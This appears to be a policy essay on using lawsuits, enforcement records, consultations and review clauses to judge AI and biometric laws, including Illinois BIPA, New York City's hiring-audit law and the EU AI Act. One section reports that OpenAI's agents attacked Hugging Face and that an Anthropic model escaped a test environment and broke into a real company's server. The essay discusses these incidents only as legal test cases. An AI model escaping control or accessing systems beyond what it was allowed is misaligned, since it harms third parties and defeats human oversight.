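Once money is at stake, companies and injured people tend to quickly find gaps in a definition that regulators can miss even after months of study. A company that asks a court to strike down a law, as xAI did when it sued over Colorado's AI law, has to explain where it thinks the law is too broad or unclear about what it forbids. When someone suffers harm and loses in court because no rule covered it, the case reveals a gap. An agency's enforcement files show which rules its staff cannot apply because a term is unclear or they have no way to get the evidence.

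A dispute enters the records only when someone decides to sue, complain or open a file, and most people with a grievance do none of these. The number of recorded disputes therefore depends as much on those decisions as on the rule.

### Why win rates mislead

If rejected applicants lost 90% of the trials they brought over AI hiring tools, that would not show that the tools are mostly fair or that the law is too weak. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) explains that people settle most disputes, and settle the clear ones most easily, so the cases that reach trial are unusual.

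Let J be the amount at stake in a lawsuit, p the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and d the defendant's estimate of the same chance. The plaintiff expects to gain pJ minus legal costs from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose dJ plus legal costs. If the expected loss is higher than the expected gain, both sides expect to do better by settling for any amount between the two, so they settle. They go to trial only if p − d is greater than their combined legal costs divided by J.

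With $100,000 at stake and costs of $20,000 a side, a case goes to court only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than 40 percentage points. In a clear case, the plaintiff might put the chance at 95% and the defendant at 90%. The plaintiff will then take anything above $75,000 and the defendant will pay up to $110,000, so they can settle. In a close case, the plaintiff might say 75% and the defendant 30%. They go to court because the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will offer at most $50,000. Small differences in how two people read the facts produce disagreements this large only when the case lies near the legal line.

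If the legislature moves the line, the close cases move with it. These figures are invented:

| Out of 100 disputes | Strict law | Lax law |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff clearly right, company settles | 75 | 15 |
| Plaintiff clearly wrong, drops the claim | 15 | 75 |
| Close case, goes to trial | 10 | 10 |
| Plaintiff wins at trial | 5 | 5 |

Companies are in the wrong in 80 disputes under the strict law and 20 under the lax one, but plaintiffs win half the trials under both laws.

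The 50% figure is the weakest part of the theory. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of the article's influence, write that most other models of litigation do not support the figure. Gelbach (2016) discusses a reply by Shavell, who showed that plaintiffs could win any share of trials, depending on what each side knows. With AI, the company usually knows more. An employer that has tested its hiring tool and found it biased will want to settle, while one with clean results will be willing to go to court. Plaintiffs would then lose most trials even if most of the tools were biased. Klerman and Lee endorse the basic point that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes. It holds under nearly all the models, and a large body of evidence confirms it.

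A regulator learns little from the percentage of cases won and much more from reading the judgments, because courts sometimes explain exactly what is wrong with the law.

### Illinois: a claim for every scan

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The law requires a company to explain in writing what it is doing and get a written release before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. People can sue without proving that they lost anything, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

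The hamburger chain White Castle made staff scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use its computers. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager there, said the company did not ask for her consent until 2018. White Castle replied that she had sued too late, because any claim arose with her first scan after the Act took effect in 2008. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that a new claim arises each time a company scans a finger or sends the scan to an outside firm without consent.

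White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or 358 violations each at the higher rate. Someone who scans in once per working day would reach that number within a year and a half. The majority replied that courts must apply clear wording even if the consequences are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise". It added that damages were discretionary, that nothing in the Act suggested legislators wanted to destroy businesses, and that the legislature should review the matter. The three dissenters would have counted only the first scan, reasoning that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once.

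The $17 billion was the defendant's own worst-case estimate, and probably no judge would have awarded it. Still, a 1% chance of losing $17 billion is an expected loss of $170 million, so a company with a good defense might pay a great deal to avoid a trial. A remedy that large makes it hard to learn whether the duty it enforces is reasonable, because hardly any company will risk asking a court.

The Illinois legislature amended the law in August 2024, about 18 months after the ruling. Each person is now allowed one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, and one for repeated disclosure to the same recipient. For 9,500 workers, the two recoveries would total between $19 million and $95 million. Companies must still obtain consent, but they can now accept an electronic signature for it. Reducing the penalty while keeping the consent requirement seems right, because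 neither the judges nor White Castle's estimate had shown a problem with requiring consent before collecting fingerprints.

It is harder to judge from the number of suits whether the amendment worked. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023) cites a Reuters count of nearly 2,000 suits between 2017 and early 2023, or roughly 325 a year, which is the obvious baseline. A drop below that rate could mean that more companies ask for consent, or only that each case is worth less to the lawyers who bring it. People also have five years to sue, so suits filed as late as 2029 can concern scans from before the amendment, and judges at first disagreed about whether the new limit applied to those suits. Sorting suits by the date of the scan instead of the date of filing would show whether companies that started scanning after August 2024 draw fewer claims than those that started before.

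### New York City: few complaints about a hiring law

The Illinois law drew attention because it led to too many lawsuits. New York City's law has the opposite problem of producing almost no complaints, which city officials have treated as reassuring.

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7, below the 0.8 that US practice treats as a warning sign. The law allows a tool that scores 0.7, but the employer must publish the figure.

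*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices. The study does not call this mass evasion, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. Two companies could therefore buy identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit it chose not to publish.

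The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 posted audits because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 5% did, about 20 needed an audit and compliance was about 90%. If 50% did, about 195 needed one and compliance was about 9%.

The published audits also have a selection problem. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, and the study suggests that employers' discretion may explain this. A bad result can help anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a poor score may reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

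In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. One company can have several, so this does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law, but it does make the city's own records very weak evidence of compliance. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, and those are probably the most conscientious.

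The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, says that three of 12 test calls got through and that the department received two complaints in two years. If those numbers are right, misrouted calls cannot be the main explanation for so few complaints. If one in four attempts succeeded, two complaints would mean about eight attempts. Even if only one in 20 did, they would mean about 40, in a city with millions of workers. It seems more likely that few rejected applicants ever learned that a covered tool had assessed them.

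Yet the department was reassured by the low number of complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that it had not received many and would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" by putting education first. She also said that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so few, set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Those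 steps would have tested its claim about non-compliance.

Sources also disagree about whether the department can investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors found proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. If the study is right, the City Council needs to amend the law. If the auditors are right, the department needs staff and the will to investigate. Neither finding helps much in judging whether the audit requirement itself is too strict or too lax, because hardly anyone has applied it.

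In 2026, the change has mostly been in expectations. DLA Piper told employers to prepare for more frequent investigations. In their August survey of AI employment law, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still highlighted the Comptroller's audit as the main development for Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. If the study covers only employees, it will miss the applicants who were never hired, whom a biased hiring tool harms most.

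### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

An enforcement case can also show that a law may not cover something its makers would have wanted covered. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell outside California's reporting rule, and it is now testing what the AI Act covers as well. So is a similar case from the same summer, in which an Anthropic model got out of a test environment. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on systemic risk since 2 August 2026.

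Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission also called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

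*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson on 6 December as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales.

The legal difficulty is that Article 2 of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Because the agents escaped during tests, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the escapes. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) contrasts these doubts with the EU's position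 that it already has the tools it needs.

Several things could defeat the argument. The exclusion covers only the time before release, so it helps little if the model was already on sale. Using an unreleased model for a company's own everyday work may also count as putting it into service, although the Act's definition refers to use in the EU, which may be hard to show for work at a lab in California. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading has some support in the Act's recitals, under which providers should reduce systemic risks over a model's whole life.

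The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not protect a system that hacked a real company. This is probably the Commission's least promising route, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose, and the system was not intended to break into a stranger's server.

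Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that the OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. That would be odd, because the duty to report would depend on legal details that make no difference to the company that was attacked. If the Commission concludes that the exclusion applies, it will have found a real but narrow gap. Lawmakers could close it by ending the exclusion once a test reaches systems whose owners never agreed to take part. This would not affect researchers whose experiments stay in the lab, and it would not require a lower compute threshold or more duties on released models.

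The case might also end without settling whether the tests are exempt. The Act lets the Commission close a case by accepting a provider's promises and making them binding. That could well be the quickest way to make the tests safer, but it would leave the next lab free to argue that its own tests are exempt. The Commission would do better to publish its view of Article 2 even if it settles everything else.

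### What to record

Most agencies count complaints received and fines imposed. The more informative figure is why they closed the files that led to no fine:

| Reason for closing the file | What many such files suggest |
|---|---|
| The company had complied | If harm continues, the rule may be too lax |
| The conduct was outside the law | A gap in coverage |
| Staff could not tell whether the law applied | Unclear wording |
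| Staff could not get the evidence | Too little power to investigate, or too few records |
| The company settled or fixed the problem | Little, unless the agency records the terms |

New York could not have built such a table from its files, because the auditors found complaints with no record of their subject or outcome. The agency should also log complaints it has to turn away, including those that belong to another office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced an online tool for reporting providers that break the Act. Complaints about conduct the Act does not cover will be some of the most useful the Commission receives, provided that it keeps them.

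Each file should record the date of the conduct as well as the date of the complaint. Otherwise, an amendment like the one in Illinois will look ineffective for years while old cases are resolved. Each settlement should have at least an anonymous entry listing the type of system, the alleged harm and the amount. Someone outside the agency should recheck a random sample of closed files, as the Comptroller did with the 32 companies, because an agency's own records will not show the problems it missed.

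Lawsuits, complaints and enforcement records don't show how many companies ought to be complying. To estimate that, inspectors have to choose companies at random, whether or not anyone has complained. If they visited 100 New York employers and found 40 using a covered tool, the true share would probably lie between 30% and 50%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to tell whether the 18 audits the students found came from nearly all the employers required to have one or from about a tenth of them.

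## Consultation responses: who answers and what can be learned

Random inspections need staff, and lawsuits take years. A government that wants to know sooner how a law is working usually publishes a list of questions and invites anyone to reply. The replies can reveal problems that nobody in government had thought of. But people choose whether to reply, so the responses do not show how common a view is.

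The European Commission ran several consultations before it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main one, a call for evidence, was open from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and covered the whole digital package, including cookies and cybersecurity. It drew 512 responses. The European Commission gives the percentages, from which the numbers follow:

| Respondents | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
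| Business associations | 35.9% | 184 |
| Companies | 27.2% | 139 |
| Citizens | 9.8% | 50 |
| NGOs | 9.4% | 48 |
| Academic and research institutions | 3.9% | 20 |
| Public authorities | 3.5% | 18 |
| Trade unions | 2.2% | 11 |
| Consumer organisations | 1.6% | 8 |
| Others | 6.6% | 34 |

Businesses and their associations sent 323 responses, about 40 times as many as consumer organisations. A quarter of all responses came from Belgium, probably because so many lobby groups have offices in Brussels.

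### What each group wanted

Among the AI Act's provisions, respondents argued most about the high-risk rules. A broad majority of business respondents, especially large companies, wanted to change the timetable but disagreed about how. Some proposed a grace period, usually of a year, during which authorities would not impose penalties. Others wanted to postpone the rules by six to 24 months, until harmonised standards were ready. Makers of medical devices, machinery, trains and cars tended to prefer rules for their own sector or a staggered start.

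Almost all the NGOs opposed a delay, as did some citizens and standards bodies. They feared it would discourage companies about to invest in compliance. The NGO Civil Liberties Union for Europe argued in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late, which companies now gave as a reason for delay. If so, the companies had some control over the evidence they were citing.

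The Commission described these positions in phrases such as "a broad majority" and gave no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 512 respondents discussed the high-risk rules.

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) wanted something different from large companies. Many asked for guidance, simpler procedures and subsidies for conformity assessments, and did not necessarily want the law changed. The split was sharper over the Data Act, an EU law on sharing data from connected products. SMEs urged the EU to implement it forcefully, while large companies wanted to postpone it by 12 to 24 months. Some of the rules that burden large companies protect small ones, so an official who combined all business responses would have missed this disagreement.

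The Commission also surveyed SMEs separately and got 106 replies, a third of them from Greece. The most common difficulty with the AI Act, named by 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules apply. Asked what would help most, 33% chose templates and toolkits, 27% a contact point for free advice and 23% staff training. All the options the Commission reports were forms of support, so a company that wanted a shorter law had no obvious way to say so. But many SMEs also asked for help in the call for evidence, where they could ask for anything, which makes the finding more credible.

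A third source was "reality checks", small meetings in which officials question companies about how a rule works in practice. The one on the AI Act took place online on 16 September 2025 and lasted two and a half hours. Ten business participants and two civil society organisations attended. A business association put the cost of compliance at €100,000 for every high-risk project. One company said that it had spent €100,000 to €150,000 on AI literacy training, and another that two people, half its legal team, worked on the Act. The Commission did not publish the calculations behind these figures. It also left out the companies' sizes, so readers cannot work out the training cost per employee.

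### Who stays silent

Suppose a record-keeping duty costs 1,000 companies €100,000 each and saves ten million people €20 each. It is worth keeping, because it prevents €200 million of harm for €100 million. If a consultation response takes €2,000 of staff time, a company can expect to gain by writing one whenever it sees more than a 2% chance that the response will get the duty repealed. A person who saves €20 from the duty would spend more than €20 worth of time writing, and so would lose out even if the response were certain to save the duty. Officials would therefore receive hundreds of responses against the duty and hardly any in favor of it.

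This is the collective action problem, which *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) puts first among the sources of bias in American rulemaking. AI makes it worse, because someone rejected by a hiring tool may have lost far more than €20 without knowing it. Consumer groups and NGOs speak for such people, but these organisations are few, and one response from a consumer group may represent millions of people.

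The US has the best evidence on whether it matters who responds, because its agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and take comments before they issue the final one. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had suggested otherwise.

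Agencies may have had good reasons for this. A company often knows exactly which clause causes trouble and what it costs, so its comment may be more useful. But an agency that gets detailed evidence only about costs will tend to make its rules too lax, even if it judges every comment fairly.

The usual ways of sorting good comments from bad can add to the problem. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on American AI policy, left out everything under two pages because short comments seldom contain much substance. That removed 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. Most of the rest were form letters. The filter is reasonable for a study of how commenters cite research, but an official who applied it would exclude most individuals. Long comments are not necessarily better, either. Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe organised groups that submit enormous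 comments, apparently to "pack the record" for a later lawsuit.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Counting responses is even less informative when people can fake them. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2017 to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies and 7.7 million apparently from a single college student. Investigators established this from internal emails, bank records and invoices, which few agencies can demand when they consult on a rule.

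Fake responses can greatly distort the result of a consultation. In October 2023 the UK health department consulted on smoking and youth vaping, and it later judged that bots had sent 76% of the responses, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses. All of the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, nearly all answered the same three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Had they been counted, about 76% of all responses would have opposed the restrictions even if every genuine respondent had supported them. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The researchers could not check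 the department's classification or find out who was behind the bots.

These bots were easy to spot because they wrote nothing. A language model could have written a different plausible argument for each one. Government Technology reported that in 2025 air quality officials in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, all through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform. The officials dropped the plan. CiviClick's founder told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign. In a similar campaign in the Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on comments said they had never sent them, which is a problem for them whatever software wrote the text.

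Officials can defend themselves by ignoring comment totals. American law allows this because it requires agencies to consider the substance of comments, not their number (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). The totals were also unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*) tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million.

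Judging comments by substance does not remove the risk from AI, though. The most thorough evidence comes from *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset that links 42.3 million comments to the provisions they discuss in thousands of American rules. Real commenters brought specialised knowledge about a third of the time, and when agencies rewrote a provision, they used commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of cases. When asked how particular rules should change, language models mostly repeated the points that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of trade unions, campaigners or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not help.

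A chatbot could still help a rejected applicant who has never read a regulation by explaining where to write and what to include. But the applicant may end up sending the employer's arguments. Officials could reduce this risk by asking individuals what happened to them, which a model cannot supply, instead of how the rule should change.

### How the question limits the answer

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its own request ten days after the Commission opened its call for evidence. *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for examples of federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The six questions covered which uses of AI the rules were holding back, which rules were responsible, which waivers agencies were failing to use, how to change rules that did not fit AI, what needed clarifying, and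 whether organisational problems got in the way, but none covered where people lacked protection.

OSTP said that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI, and it asked for changes that would preserve the aims of existing rules. The request is a sensible way to find outdated requirements, such as a safety test that assumes a human driver. But it had no question for respondents who thought federal rules on AI too lax, so the replies cannot show whether those rules are too strict overall, even if every reply names a barrier.

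The Commission's consultation on high-risk systems in June and July 2025 was more balanced. Its fifth section covered possible changes to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and asked what to add as well as what to clarify. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* shows that every participant was supposed to answer that section. The form also asked for practical cases, but it was available only in English, which probably kept out some of the people the high-risk rules protect.

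The September call for evidence, by comparison, was about simplification from the start. Liberties was surprised that it suggested no negative consequences for fundamental rights. An official who compared its responses with those from the summer could easily mistake the effect of a different question for a change of opinion.

Asking people directly whether a law is too strict doesn't work well either. In another Commission consultation, on data laws, 70% of the 110 people who answered were uncertain whether the benefits outweighed the costs, even though they were interested enough to fill in a long questionnaire. The answer depends on harms that did not happen, which respondents can't observe any better than officials can.

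### What responses are good for

Consultations are most reliable on points that an official can check without trusting the respondent. If a company says that two laws require the same document, for example, the official can compare the two forms. Respondents of every kind complained about how the AI Act fits with the GDPR, and businesses of all sizes said that some of the Act's definitions were unclear. The Commission noted that respondents often wanted clarity about the existing rules more than new ones.

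Agreement between opponents is even stronger evidence. Liberties, which wanted no weakening of the Act, complained that official guidelines did not explain what counts as a "narrow procedural task", one of the grounds for exempting a system from the high-risk rules. Companies also wanted the high-risk category clarified. When both sides find a term unclear, it probably is, and guidance can fix it without making the rule stricter or laxer. The Commission took the summer responses into account in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high risk AI systems*.

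Claims that rules overlap need more careful checking. Industry groups want to merge the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights with the assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Liberties says the two differ in form and scope. An official could settle much of this disagreement by completing both assessments for ten real systems and listing the issues that only one assessment revealed.

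Cost claims improve when a participant has a reason to challenge them. At the reality check on cookies, a business association said that a banner cost a medium-sized publisher €100,000 to €500,000 a year. A civil society representative replied that a standard banner cost almost nothing. In the SME survey, most of the 20 companies that gave a figure paid between €50 and €1,500 a year. The Commission's presentation to member states, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), used €400 per website. A large publisher may well pay more than a small shop, but without the objection and the survey, the association's figure would have been the only one available.

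The same approach would work for AI. Officials could ask every company that reports a cost to give its number of staff, the number of systems covered and what it spent before the Act. Instead of relying on volunteers to describe the harm, they could also pay a few hundred randomly chosen job applicants for an hour of their time, and ask whether they knew that a system had assessed them and whether they had tried to challenge the result. This would cost little compared with the sums at stake, and it would provide the same kind of evidence from the people the Act protects as companies already supply.

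### The Ombudsman and urgent proposals

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals, on migrant smuggling, farm policy and companies' duties to check their supply chains. The Ombudsman made no finding on the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Commission had called all three urgent and skipped the impact assessments and public consultations that its own rules normally require. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), those rules allow exceptions for urgency but do not define it, so political leaders could call almost anything urgent. The Commission had also kept poor records of its reasons and published its supporting analysis late. In the supply chain case, it gave its own departments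 less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

The Commission replied in February 2026. It maintained that it had objective reasons to hurry, but agreed to record and explain future exceptions and to publish its analysis within three months of a proposal. It promised only to reflect on how to define urgency. In April it listed the factors it would consider, including "political context creating a need for urgent action". The Ombudsman called that too vague and closed the cases in June, but promised to watch how the Commission applied its revised rules.

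The decision matters for AI because the Commission now plans to rely mainly on a call for evidence in urgent cases, with reality checks as an option. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough, because a call for evidence comes before the Commission has worked out its options, and because it was unclear whether reality checks represent all sides fairly. The Commission had used both for the AI amendment. It had also surveyed SMEs and published its analysis alongside the proposal, which was more than it had done in the three cases. But it closed the call for evidence on 14 October and published the proposal on 19 November. Liberties called the process "little more than a box-ticking exercise" because so little time was left to consider the replies.

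A short second round on the drafted text would have let people respond to the actual dates for the high-risk rules. Officials could then have asked companies what they would do with the extra time and asked consumer groups which harms they expected in the meantime. The first round had mostly collected opinions on whether to delay the rules.

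## Review clauses and sunset provisions: making lawmakers look again

Officials can skip consultations that are left to their discretion, so legislators who don't trust a future government to review a law can write that duty into it. A review clause requires an authority to assess the law by a set date or at regular intervals. A sunset provision goes further and ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The EU's AI Act relies on review clauses, while Utah put an expiry date on its AI law.

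### What Article 112 requires

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the timetable in the AI Act as legislators first passed it:

| Deadline | What the Commission has to assess |
|---|---|
| Every year from August 2025 | The list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses |
| August 2028, then every four years | The broad areas that high-risk uses belong to, the transparency duties, and how supervision works |
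| August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency |
| August 2031 | Enforcement |

The Commission can change only a small part of the rules it reviews without new legislation. It can use delegated acts to add, change or remove individual high-risk uses and to move the compute threshold. Changing the bans or adding a new high-risk area requires a full legislative procedure. The power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. The yearly reviews last only as long as that power does.

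The review dates fit badly with the postponement of the high-risk rules, which now start to apply to listed uses in December 2027. A report due in August 2028 could draw on eight months of experience, and one due in August 2029 on 20 months. Under the Commission's guidance, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data, according to *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, a 2018 report by the European Court of Auditors. Three years of data on the listed uses would not exist until December 2030, and the next review of the whole Act after 2029 would come in 2033.

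Article 112 also requires the Commission's four-yearly reports, which begin in 2028, to cover the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the standards available, and the number of companies that have entered the market since the Act began to apply. It does not mention compliance costs, incidents, or companies that left. The Commission is free to study those too, but nobody has to collect the figures in advance. The Commission also does not have to act on what it finds, since it must propose amendments only "if necessary". Kolt and colleagues found the same pattern in American and Chinese AI frameworks, which include ways to adapt but do not specify what information should prompt a change.

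### The tests for adding and removing items

The AI Act gives no criteria for adding new bans, so the European Commission inferred two from the Act's purpose in its first yearly report. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that no existing ban covers, and other EU laws must not cover it either.

Under the Act, a new high-risk use must belong to one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. The Commission considers how severe and how likely the harm is, how widely people will use the system and what data it processes. However, nobody has measured the risk of the uses already on the list.

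To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. In the first section's invented example, moving from the strict rule to the middle one was worthwhile because costs fell by more than harm rose. The Commission could not make such a change by delegated act, because protection would fall. It can remove only uses that do little harm or whose harm another EU law already prevents.

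There is a good argument for this restriction. A delegated act gets less scrutiny than an ordinary law, and elected legislators may want to keep for themselves any decision that trades people's rights against companies' money. But the restriction makes the yearly review a poor tool for correcting a rule that is too strict. If Parliament mistakenly lists a use that is expensive to regulate and where regulation adds little safety, that use stays on the list until Parliament and the member states pass an amendment.

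### The first yearly report

The report was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed that deadline. The Commission also missed the expected April date and published the report on 20 May 2026. The evidence was old by then, because the Commission had consulted the member states in May and June 2025, closed its public consultation on 18 July 2025 and stopped counting incidents on 31 May 2025.

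Most governments saw no need for changes. Nine confirmed in writing that they did not want to amend the bans, and seven said the same about the high-risk list. Their main reason was that it was too early, since the bans had applied for only a few months and authorities could not yet enforce them. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, and the guidelines explaining them did not exist. This is a strong argument against changing the lists in 2025. It also suggests that legislators scheduled the first review too early to answer the question they asked, although an early review can still find harms that no rule covers.

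A few governments raised specific concerns. One suggested banning AI systems designed to develop or spread malware, and the Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk. Another wanted to add systems that decide on driving, firearms or explosives permits, but the Commission found little evidence of high risk. On AI tutors for self-study, the Commission pointed to limited evidence of harm and a lack of recorded incidents. The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety, since a pupil who learns the wrong thing from a tutoring app seldom makes the news.

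Self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support but are not sold as medical devices, were a harder case. One government asked whether they should count as high-risk, and respondents to the consultation repeatedly raised the same concern. The Commission answered that medical device law covers some of them, that the ban on manipulative systems might cover the most harmful, and that companies have to tell users they are talking to a machine. It accepted that most of the others fit no use on the high-risk list. They probably fall outside the list's eight areas too, since health in general is not one of them. If so, the Commission could not add them by delegated act however strong the evidence became, and it does not have to consider new areas until August 2028.

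### How the Commission counted opinions

The public consultation drew 547 responses, 409 from organisations and 138 from individuals. Companies sent 150, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations five. Around 20% of respondents suggested additions to the high-risk list, and slightly more than 10% suggested new bans. The Commission reported that a substantial number considered the high-risk list adequate, and that most respondents did not want to remove anything from the high-risk list or the list of bans.

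In a footnote, the Commission explains that it counted people who left the question blank as satisfied, but it doesn't say there how many did. If half of all respondents skipped the question on high-risk uses, then 40% of those who expressed a view wanted more uses classed as high-risk. Counting blanks this way made the law look more complete than the answers implied. The Commission had treated blanks in much the same way in its survey of AI Pact signatories, where the method made the law look less burdensome.

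Many of the proposals concerned essential services. Respondents pointed out that the list covers AI in life and health insurance but not in car or home insurance, and that it does not clearly cover software for screening tenants. Others wanted to add debt collection to the list, or to extend the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools to migration. The Commission promised to clarify some of these points in its guidelines and to monitor the rest.

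### Sorting 3,791 incidents

The Commission then sorted the 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor into six categories. It gave rough shares for some of them:

| Category | Share | Studied further? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or covered well enough by other laws | Almost half | No |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and cars | About 10% | No |
| Covered by transparency duties, such as unlabelled deepfakes | Not given | No |
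| Hypothetical risks | Not given | No |
| Possible banned practices | About 20% | Yes |
| Possible high-risk uses | About 10% | Yes |

That leaves roughly 1,100 incidents that the Commission examined more closely, checking about 760 against the bans and 380 against the high-risk list. It gave no exact counts because the database contains only short summaries of news stories and it could not classify many incidents with confidence.

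Most of the excluded incidents were not evidence of a gap. Nearly half concerned matters such as copyright, privacy or military AI. But the Commission also excluded incidents involving regulated products and unlabelled deepfakes because it expected the Act to reduce them once the relevant rules applied. That was reasonable in 2025, when those rules had not yet taken effect. In later reviews, these incidents will be the most important to study, to see whether the harm continues.

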